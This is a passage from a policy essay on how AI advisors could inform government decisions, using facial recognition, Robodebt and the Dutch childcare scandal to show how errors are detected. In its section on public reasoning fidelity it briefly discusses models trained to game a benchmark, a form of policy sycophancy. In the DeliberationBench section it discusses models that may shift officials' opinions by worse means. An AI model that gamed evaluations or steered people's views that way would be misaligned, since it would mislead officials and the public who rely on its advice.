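Officials can combine sources without averaging them. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Nelson argues that finding out what a society values takes several methods, because a poll captures opinion on a changing issue at one moment. Nelson cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which over 90% supported freedom of speech and physical liberty, and over 80% supported privacy. Many people who support the cameras in one poll would probably support privacy in another. Averaging the results hides this conflict,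 but officials can ask people in a discussion what they would do about it.

The arithmetic is still useful if the advisor reports the threshold instead of picking a weight. The advisor can tell the minister that the majority position in the poll prevails only if current opinion gets more than a third of the weight, and the minister can say in public whether it should.

### Giving each source its own questions

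Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, note that no definition of the public interest is universally shared, and that many theorists think people have to define it separately for each issue. An advisor could go further and define it separately for each part of a single policy. This would avoid using a poll to measure a camera's accuracy or relying on an engineer to decide how much privacy matters.

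In the invented city, the trial shows how often the cameras are wrong. The panel, which has heard the evidence, decides how many false alerts are tolerable for each wanted person found. Suppose it allows two. The citywide plan would produce just over six and the two-site plan 1.25, so only the two-site plan passes. A poll can show where residents least want cameras. The law limits who may go on the watchlist. This limit matters because police watchlists have included hundreds of children, some as young as 12, according to the human rights group Liberty.

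But whoever sorts the questions has much of the power that the rule was supposed to share out. The police might call the acceptable number of false alerts an operational matter and leave it to their engineers. A campaigner might call it a question of rights and go to court, and a mayor might call it a question of priorities and commission a poll. They would probably get different answers. The rule works best for questions whose type nobody disputes, such as what the error rate is.

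### The case for recommending nothing

An advisor could instead describe what each source found without recommending anything. The simplest argument for this is that officials answer to voters and an advisor doesn't. A minister who approves the cameras can lose an election over them. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that people can hold an official to account only if the official's reasons are fairly consistent. A model has nothing at stake and can write a plausible defence of the cameras in one answer and of a ban in the next.

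*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues that oaths, statutes and rulings get part of their meaning from the duties and accountability behind them. On this view, a model trained on text alone learns only their wording, so it tends to treat a question of public duty as an ordinary request for advice.

Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that there is a single collective will. Polls and panels can produce reasonable pictures of it, but each picture depends on how it was made. They think officials should use these pictures like a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing the route. They worry less about a mismatch between government and public than about leaders who claim to have removed it, because leaders who claim to embody what the people want can silence opponents in the name of a will those opponents supposedly share. An advisor that told the minister "the city wants cameras"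 would encourage such claims. If it reported 62% and 44% side by side, the minister would find it harder to claim to speak for the whole city.

Lazar and Manuali worry about the people who lose. A resident who loses a vote can see how she lost, which gives her some reason to accept the result. If a language model recommends the cameras, she can't reproduce its judgment or be sure that nobody tampered with its instructions. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to help citizens find and understand information. But they think models could eventually summarise consultations well enough, if developers tested for the right things.

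Some people with much higher hopes for AI in politics set a similar limit. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to bring deliberation to thousands of people at a time, but they write that it should "inform and enable choices, not make them". Anthis and colleagues included a version of this limit in their agents' instructions. An agent could predict that the person it represented would accept a proposal, but it could not accept or reject one for that person. An AI policy advisor with the same limit could write that the panel would probably reject the cameras, but it could not write that the city should reject them.

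There is also some evidence that people on opposite sides accept reports of disagreement. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. When an answer gave each side a short paragraph, approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average. Approval was higher for answers that took the rater's own side, but by less than 10%. By contrast, the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side. These results suggest that an advisor could keep the trust of ministers from different parties by reporting both positions, though approval doesn't show that a report is accurate or complete.

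These arguments show that a person should make the decision, but they don't rule out giving that person a recommendation. Civil servants aren't elected either, and they advise ministers every day. But a minister can question a civil servant about last year's advice. Different officials' biases also partly cancel out, as Lazar and Manuali point out, while one model's bias can affect every department that uses it. Models that judge people's interests also tend to fall back on their own default positions. So there is a good case for an AI policy advisor to be more restrained than a human one.

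### Why a neutral report still steers

An advisor that recommends nothing still decides which options to describe, which numbers to put first and whose objections to include. Lazar and Manuali concede that any summary is likely to help one side more than the other.

Britain's recent consultation on facial recognition shows how much the choice of question can matter. It opened in December 2025 and asked, among other things, when police should use the technology and what safeguards they need. StopWatch, a group that campaigns on police stop and search, complained that ministers were asking how to use it instead of whether to, while planning to increase camera vans from 10 to 50. Liberty said the view that police should never use live facial recognition was legitimate. But because the Home Office and the police were already committed to the technology, Liberty used the consultation to seek safeguards.

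In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* reported public support for a specific law on these technologies. That may well be true, but people who want more cameras and people who want almost none can both support such a law. An AI system could summarise every response accurately and still pass on the assumption that the cameras will stay.

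The choice of statistic can also influence a minister. In the invented case, the advisor could truthfully write that 99.99% of passers-by are not misidentified, or that six in seven alerts are wrong. A minister who reads only one of these figures will probably get the wrong impression.

Reports of public opinion can also hide a compromise. Consultation platforms that let people vote on each other's proposals sometimes use a model to guess the votes people didn't cast. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) gives an example in which 75% of the guesses are right, but a proposal with 80% approval appears to have only 40%. A minister relying on those results would think a widely supported proposal was divisive.

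Someone has to decide what the sides are, even in a carefully balanced report. Stray and colleagues defined them with one survey question per issue. If the question were whether police should use live facial recognition, a resident who wants it only at the station would fit neither side well. A two-sided report could therefore leave out the plan most likely to end the dispute.

An advisor who refuses to recommend still influences the decision, and that influence can be harder to notice than a recommendation because critics can't object to an omission unless they know what is missing. A minister who receives three findings and no way to compare them can also just quote the 62%.

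The advisor should disclose its choices and make its recommendations conditional. It should check rights first, because majority support for the cameras doesn't mean that the people they misidentify have consented. If the poll and the panel still conflict, the advisor should report this and explain which policy follows if the poll has more authority and which follows if the panel does. This leaves the value judgment to the minister without presenting the report as neutral.

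### What the briefing note would contain

In the invented case, a note of two or three pages could cover the following.

1. The options are citywide cameras, cameras at two sites, no cameras, and a pause until Parliament legislates. Gikay (2026) lists a ban and a moratorium among the common proposals, so leaving them out would need a reason. The note says who drew up the list and what they rejected.
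2. On the trial data, the citywide plan fails the necessity step, because two sites produced all the true alerts. The note says that a longer trial could reverse this finding, names the lawyer who checked it, and treats protests as a separate question.
3. The cameras produced 50 false alerts and eight true ones from 500,000 faces. The note gives the same figures for each site and ethnic group, with the Met's much lower error rate for comparison.
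4. The poll found 62% support (59% to 65%) and the panel ended at 44% (37% to 51%). The note gives the dates and exact questions, the reasons people gave for changing their minds, and the reasons of those who didn't. It says prominently that neither group considered the two-site plan.
5. If the minister thinks current opinion should decide, the next step is a new poll on the two-site plan. If the minister thinks informed opinion should decide, the panel should consider that plan before anyone installs a camera. If the minister wants to combine the two results for the original plan, it has a majority only when the poll counts for more than a third.
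6. The note names the official who will make the decision and the one who will record mistaken stops and arrests. A letter published by the UK Parliament asks the Home Office how it keeps track of arrests that rely on a wrong facial recognition match, and the city should be able to answer that question before the cameras go up.

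## How errors would be detected

Suppose the invented city installs cameras at two sites, and a year later many residents are angry about them. The advisor may have misread the evidence, it may have read it correctly but pursued the wrong target, or the police may have carried out a sound plan badly. Officials need to know which happened, because a more accurate poll won't help if the police are ignoring the plan.

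### Measurement, target and execution

If officers logged only the false alerts that led to a stop, and the advisor therefore counted ten a month when there were 30, the city has a measurement error. Anyone with the cameras' raw records could find it by recounting. When an advisor summarises a consultation, the equivalent check is to compare the summary with the original letters. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that AI summaries of public input should preserve disagreement, let readers trace each point back to the evidence, and let the people they describe contest them. An official could test whether disagreement is being lost by adding 20 letters with an unusual objection to a copy of the data and checking whether the objection appears in the resulting summary.

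If the plan tells officers to check each match before stopping anyone and they don't, the fault is in the city's execution. The advisor's accuracy scores can't show this. Someone has to follow a random sample of alerts from the camera to the street and compare what officers did with what the plan required. If the city blames the advisor instead, it will replace the model and the wrongful stops will continue.

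Target error is the hardest to find. Suppose the advisor correctly reports that 62% of residents want the cameras, but majority support does not justify exposing innocent people to wrongful stops. New polls will confirm the 62%, so the advisor will score well on its own measure. Improving its accuracy would only make it more confident in the same recommendation.

Züger and colleagues designed an interview-based audit that examines whether an AI project has publicly justified its use of AI, involved the people it affects, and let outsiders test it. They don't treat the public interest itself as something an audit can verify. A project could do all three and still pursue the wrong goal, but its critics would at least know what that goal was.

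Evidence that the advisor has the wrong target has to come from something other than the measure it uses, such as a record of which groups keep losing. If a minority had an even chance of losing from each of 20 unrelated recommendations, it would lose from 18 or more of them only about once in 5,000 times. A group that loses that often has good reason to demand a rights check, even if every poll was accurate. A department could also run the advisor on each case once per target and list the cases where the recommendations differ. Officials would then know which decisions to revisit once they could see the consequences, though the list wouldn't show which target was right.

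### Forecasts against polls and votes

Anyone can check how well an advisor reads stated preferences if it commits to its forecasts before polling starts. For each poll, the advisor records the exact question, its estimate and a range. If it gives 90% ranges for 20 polls, about 18 of the results should fall inside them. If only 12 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated advisor would score that low less than once in 2,000 times.

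The polls must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may reproduce results it was trained on. The department should also check that the advisor is more accurate than a simpler method, such as repeating the result of the last poll on the same question.

Votes are a less direct check because voters differ from the people a pollster reaches and, as with referendums on assemblies' proposals, the question on the ballot may differ from the one the advisor answered.

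Passing these tests shows only that an advisor can predict public opinion. It would pass just as easily if a campaign had misled the public. It might pass more easily if its own summaries had helped form the opinions it was predicting, so some of the test polls should cover topics on which the department hasn't published the advisor's advice.

### Panels against other panels

A single mini-public can't show whether its conclusion came from the arguments or from the people who ran it. A second panel can help if different organisers recruit the members, write the briefing and choose the experts without consulting the first team. If one panel on the social media ban finishes with 44% support and the other with 46%, the choice of organiser probably made little difference, though the agreement means less if both teams hired the same experts. If they finish at 44% and 64%, the advisor shouldn't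 cite either figure without trying to explain the gap.

Each panel also needs a control group, so that the advisor doesn't credit the discussion with a change that came from the news. Organisers should survey both groups again some months later. The follow-up survey to the Dallas Deliberative Poll couldn't show whether people had returned to their earlier views because they forgot the arguments or heard better ones. A better follow-up would ask participants what persuaded them and briefly quiz them on the original arguments.

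### Rulings, complaints and error rates

A court ruling is the most authoritative evidence that a policy violates a right, but it usually comes late and depends on someone being able to sue. Complaints arrive sooner, but their number is a poor guide to how common errors are, because many people don't know that an official has made a mistake, or can't face the paperwork.

The share of appeals that succeed is more informative than the number of appeals. If 40 people out of 100,000 appeal a decision and 30 of them win, the department has a problem, even though few people appealed. It can't conclude that 75% of all its decisions are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. To estimate the overall error rate, it should recheck a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. If 60 out of 300 are wrong, the overall rate is probably between 15% and 25%.

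Auditors also need error rates by group. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 valid claims, an error rate of 2%. If 500 of the claimants belong to a minority and suffer 105 of the errors, their error rate is 21%, compared with 1% for everyone else. A random sample of 300 claims would include only about 15 from the minority and perhaps three of the errors affecting them, so the auditor should sample that group separately.

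### Changing one detail

A much faster test, whatever the target, is to give the advisor the same case again after changing one detail that shouldn't matter. An official can reword the question, translate the papers, reverse the order of the options or try another company's model. Models have given different judgments about rights when researchers changed the language or the format of the answer, so a department should expect some differences.

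An official checking the advisor should first repeat the original case many times, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the advisor recommends closing a Traveller site in 30 out of 50 attempts, but in 45 out of 50 when the official replaces "site" with "encampment". Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the advice depends partly on the choice of word. To test for prejudice, the official could also replace the Travellers with ten other families in otherwise identical circumstances.

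If the advice changes, the test doesn't show which version is right. If it doesn't change, both versions may be wrong.

### Public reasoning fidelity

In July 2026 Frazier and Reddie proposed testing models for "public reasoning fidelity" before the US government chooses which to use. This measures how closely a model's decisions and reasons match those of a representative panel of the public that has seen the same material.

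A committee of specialists and members of the public would write hypothetical cases for one field, such as policing, and keep them sealed until the test so that developers couldn't train on them. For each case, the committee would assemble the facts and the competing arguments. Organisers would draw a panel by lot to resemble the people concerned. A panel on immigration cases, for example, would reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. The panel and the model would each read the same material, reach a decision and explain it. The committee would score the model on whether its decision was similar to the panel's and whether its reasons reflected the same concerns, priorities and limits.

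Scoring the reasons matters because a model can agree with a panel by coincidence. Suppose a panel rejects citywide cameras because of wrongful stops, and a model advises against them because they are expensive. If the price fell, the model would recommend cameras that the panel still opposed. Frazier and Reddie don't explain how much weight the reasons should have, and a committee would have a lot of discretion in judging whether two explanations share the same priorities. Scoring would be fairer if the scorers didn't know which explanation came from the model.

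Frazier and Reddie worry most about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. If a high score wins contracts, developers will train their models to get one, and may neglect methods that would help the models reason better than the public does. Frazier and Reddie call this a kind of sycophancy in policy analysis. Sealing the cases only partly prevents it. Developers can study each set after its first use, so the committee has to keep writing new ones, and even then a developer could train a model to imitate panels in general.

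The score also can't detect a target error, because a model scores higher when it shares the panel's mistakes. Frazier and Reddie therefore want officials to look for the reason when a model and the public disagree, since the law or technical facts may justify the gap. On issues that divide the parties, such as abortion and guns, they would instead test whether a model can represent each side's reasoning fairly. On technical questions such as bank capital rules, they expect panels to follow whichever expert framing is most persuasive, so the score would partly measure agreement with the committee that prepared the case. Having two committees prepare the same case separately would show how much the framing matters.

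To protect the process from politicians, Frazier and Reddie want Congress to create a commission in which no party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. Members would serve staggered six-year terms, and a president could remove them only for cause. The panels need less protection because their members are chosen by lottery, so nobody can fill them with allies.

### How many people a panel needs

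Small panels will miss gaps that matter. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of an informed public would approve a policy, but the true figure is 55%. A department wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is right (95% confidence) and an 80% chance of noticing a gap of this size if the model is wrong (80% power). If d is the gap, the number of panel members it needs is about:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

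The 1.960 comes from the confidence level and the 0.842 from the statistical power. Detecting a ten-point gap takes about 196 people, and detecting a five-point gap (d = 0.05) takes about 785, because halving the gap quadruples the required panel size. The 471 people who completed South Korea's Deliberative Poll on nuclear reactors would have been enough to detect a gap of about six and a half points.

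The formula treats the model's answer as fixed and the panel members as independent. Comparing two panels takes twice as many people in each, or about 390 for a ten-point gap, because both results contain sampling error. People who deliberate together also influence each other, which raises the number needed further. Minority opinion is the hardest to check because a group that makes up a tenth of the population would have about 78 members on a panel of 785, enough to detect only a gap of about 16 points.

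Deliberation on this scale is expensive, so a government could probably afford it only for a few important uses of AI.

### DeliberationBench

An advisor could also affect policy by changing the minds of the officials who talk to it. DeliberationBench, which Hewitt and colleagues published in March 2026, offers a way to test for this influence. In their experiment with 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals, talking to a model tended to move opinion in the same direction as earlier Deliberative Polls had, but it did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

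The researchers randomly gave each participant one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Among those who discussed policy, about 44% thought the conversation had changed their views. In the control group, which didn't discuss policy, the researchers found no association with the results of the polls.

Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the policy conversations, whereas they had become less spread out in the polls. The increase wasn't significantly larger than the one in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people may have heard what they wanted to hear from the models, which is less likely with an opponent in person. They didn't test this explanation.

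Half of the experiment's 12 topics were about how chatbots should behave, so the results provide less evidence about taxes or benefits than readers might expect from the number of proposals. The researchers also left out issues such as immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. They warn against training models to match the benchmark, since a model might move people in the same direction as a poll by worse means, or in the opposite direction because it had better information.

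The benchmark is therefore most useful for flagging possible problems. If a model shifts people's views in the opposite direction from deliberation, someone should read the conversations to find out why, especially if its developer stands to profit from the change.

### Robodebt

Tests like these are useful only if somebody acts on the results. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not a language model, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits.

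The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. A woman might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job, claim a benefit and correctly report no income. The system would assign her A$500 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. If she couldn't prove otherwise, the government would demand repayment. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

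Averaging was a measurement error that the department could have found in its own records. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, who ruled against the scheme as a tribunal member, explains that only 7% of clients had the stable earnings the method assumed. But the government had a reason not to look. It expected the budget measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and every false debt counted as progress toward that target.

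Officials received several warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Officials left averaging out of the proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 |
| From 2016 | A tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging | The department neither appealed nor stopped |
| Early 2017 | Public criticism grew, and the Ombudsman investigated | An official misled the Ombudsman, who cleared the scheme in April |
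| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law | The government ended the scheme in November |

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. An earlier royal commission had found that Morrison should have asked why the legal warning had disappeared.

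Carney counts 220 tribunal rulings against the scheme. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced Morrison's, gave the number as 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Both say the department appealed none of them. The tribunal heard these cases in private, and an appeal would have made them public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that an official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

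The number of complaints would have been falsely reassuring. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, only 106 people had appealed to the tribunal against a decision by the automated system in the financial year up to 28 February 2017. Carney estimates that the tribunal dealt with five in every 10,000 of the false debts. A regular report on how many of these appeals succeeded, and why, would have been much harder to dismiss.

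The royal commission concluded that by the start of 2017, "Robodebt's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent", but the scheme continued for almost three more years. In June 2026 Beach approved A$475 million in further compensation, and expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

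The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, publish important tribunal rulings, and give officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) says agencies should also tell their senior executives every quarter how often the tribunal overturns their decisions. Its postscript describes a new dispute, in which the tribunal cast doubt in August 2024 on how the Department of Social Services recalculated another set of debts. In October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. Unlike in Robodebt, the department disagreed publicly, so others could challenge its position.

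### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Australia the tribunal was right and the department ignored it, but in the Netherlands the highest administrative court made the same mistake as the officials. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. It interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove a small payment towards childcare might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

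The tax authority also used a risk model to choose which claims to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority later found this discriminatory. The tax authority could have compared its error rates for citizens and non-citizens at any time, since it already had the data. Outsiders couldn't make the comparison, much as they couldn't check SyRI, the fraud-detection system that a court stopped in 2020.

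In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised her superiors that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. They didn't follow her advice, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also criticised the authority's treatment of these parents and recommended compensation. The case attracted wide attention in September 2018, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In 2026 Palmen is the state secretary in charge of redress for the parents, a post the cabinet still has.

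Lawyers inside both governments had identified the problem years before it became a national scandal, but their superiors could ignore the advice. An agency that uses an AI policy advisor should therefore require a named senior official to answer every legal warning in writing by a deadline, and should send the warning and the answer to an outside auditor. The auditor can then see which warnings the agency has ignored, even if no claimant sues.

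### One model in many agencies

Robodebt was confined to benefits, but if welfare, policing and transport departments all rely on the same language model, a single error could affect all three at once.

Suppose ten departments have different advisors, and each independently misses a certain kind of rights objection one time in ten. All ten will miss the same objection only one time in ten billion, so someone will almost certainly notice it. If all ten departments use the same model, they may all miss it one time in ten, and officials who compare notes will then find no disagreement to alert them to the error.

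Frazier and Reddie also worry that officials who share one model and use it every day will gradually adopt its assumptions and framing of problems. They would test models separately for each field, so the police and the army might end up with different ones. They admit that always choosing the model closest to the public could make policy proposals too similar.

Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models influenced people's opinions, even though participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Different companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes when they predict polls.

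Agencies need some analyses done without a model to compare with its output. Britain could randomly select 12 of its roughly 600 consultations each year and have civil servants read every response before they see any AI output. That sample would be too small to measure a low error rate, but it might show that the model keeps leaving out the same kind of objection. Agencies should also keep a common set of past cases and rerun them whenever the developer updates the model, because an update could introduce the same new error in every agency at once.

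A shared model makes some errors easier to correct, since one fix can reach every agency. But the fix won't change decisions officials have already made. Each agency needs a record of which version of the model was used to advise on each decision, so that when one agency finds an error, the others can find and reopen the decisions it may have affected.
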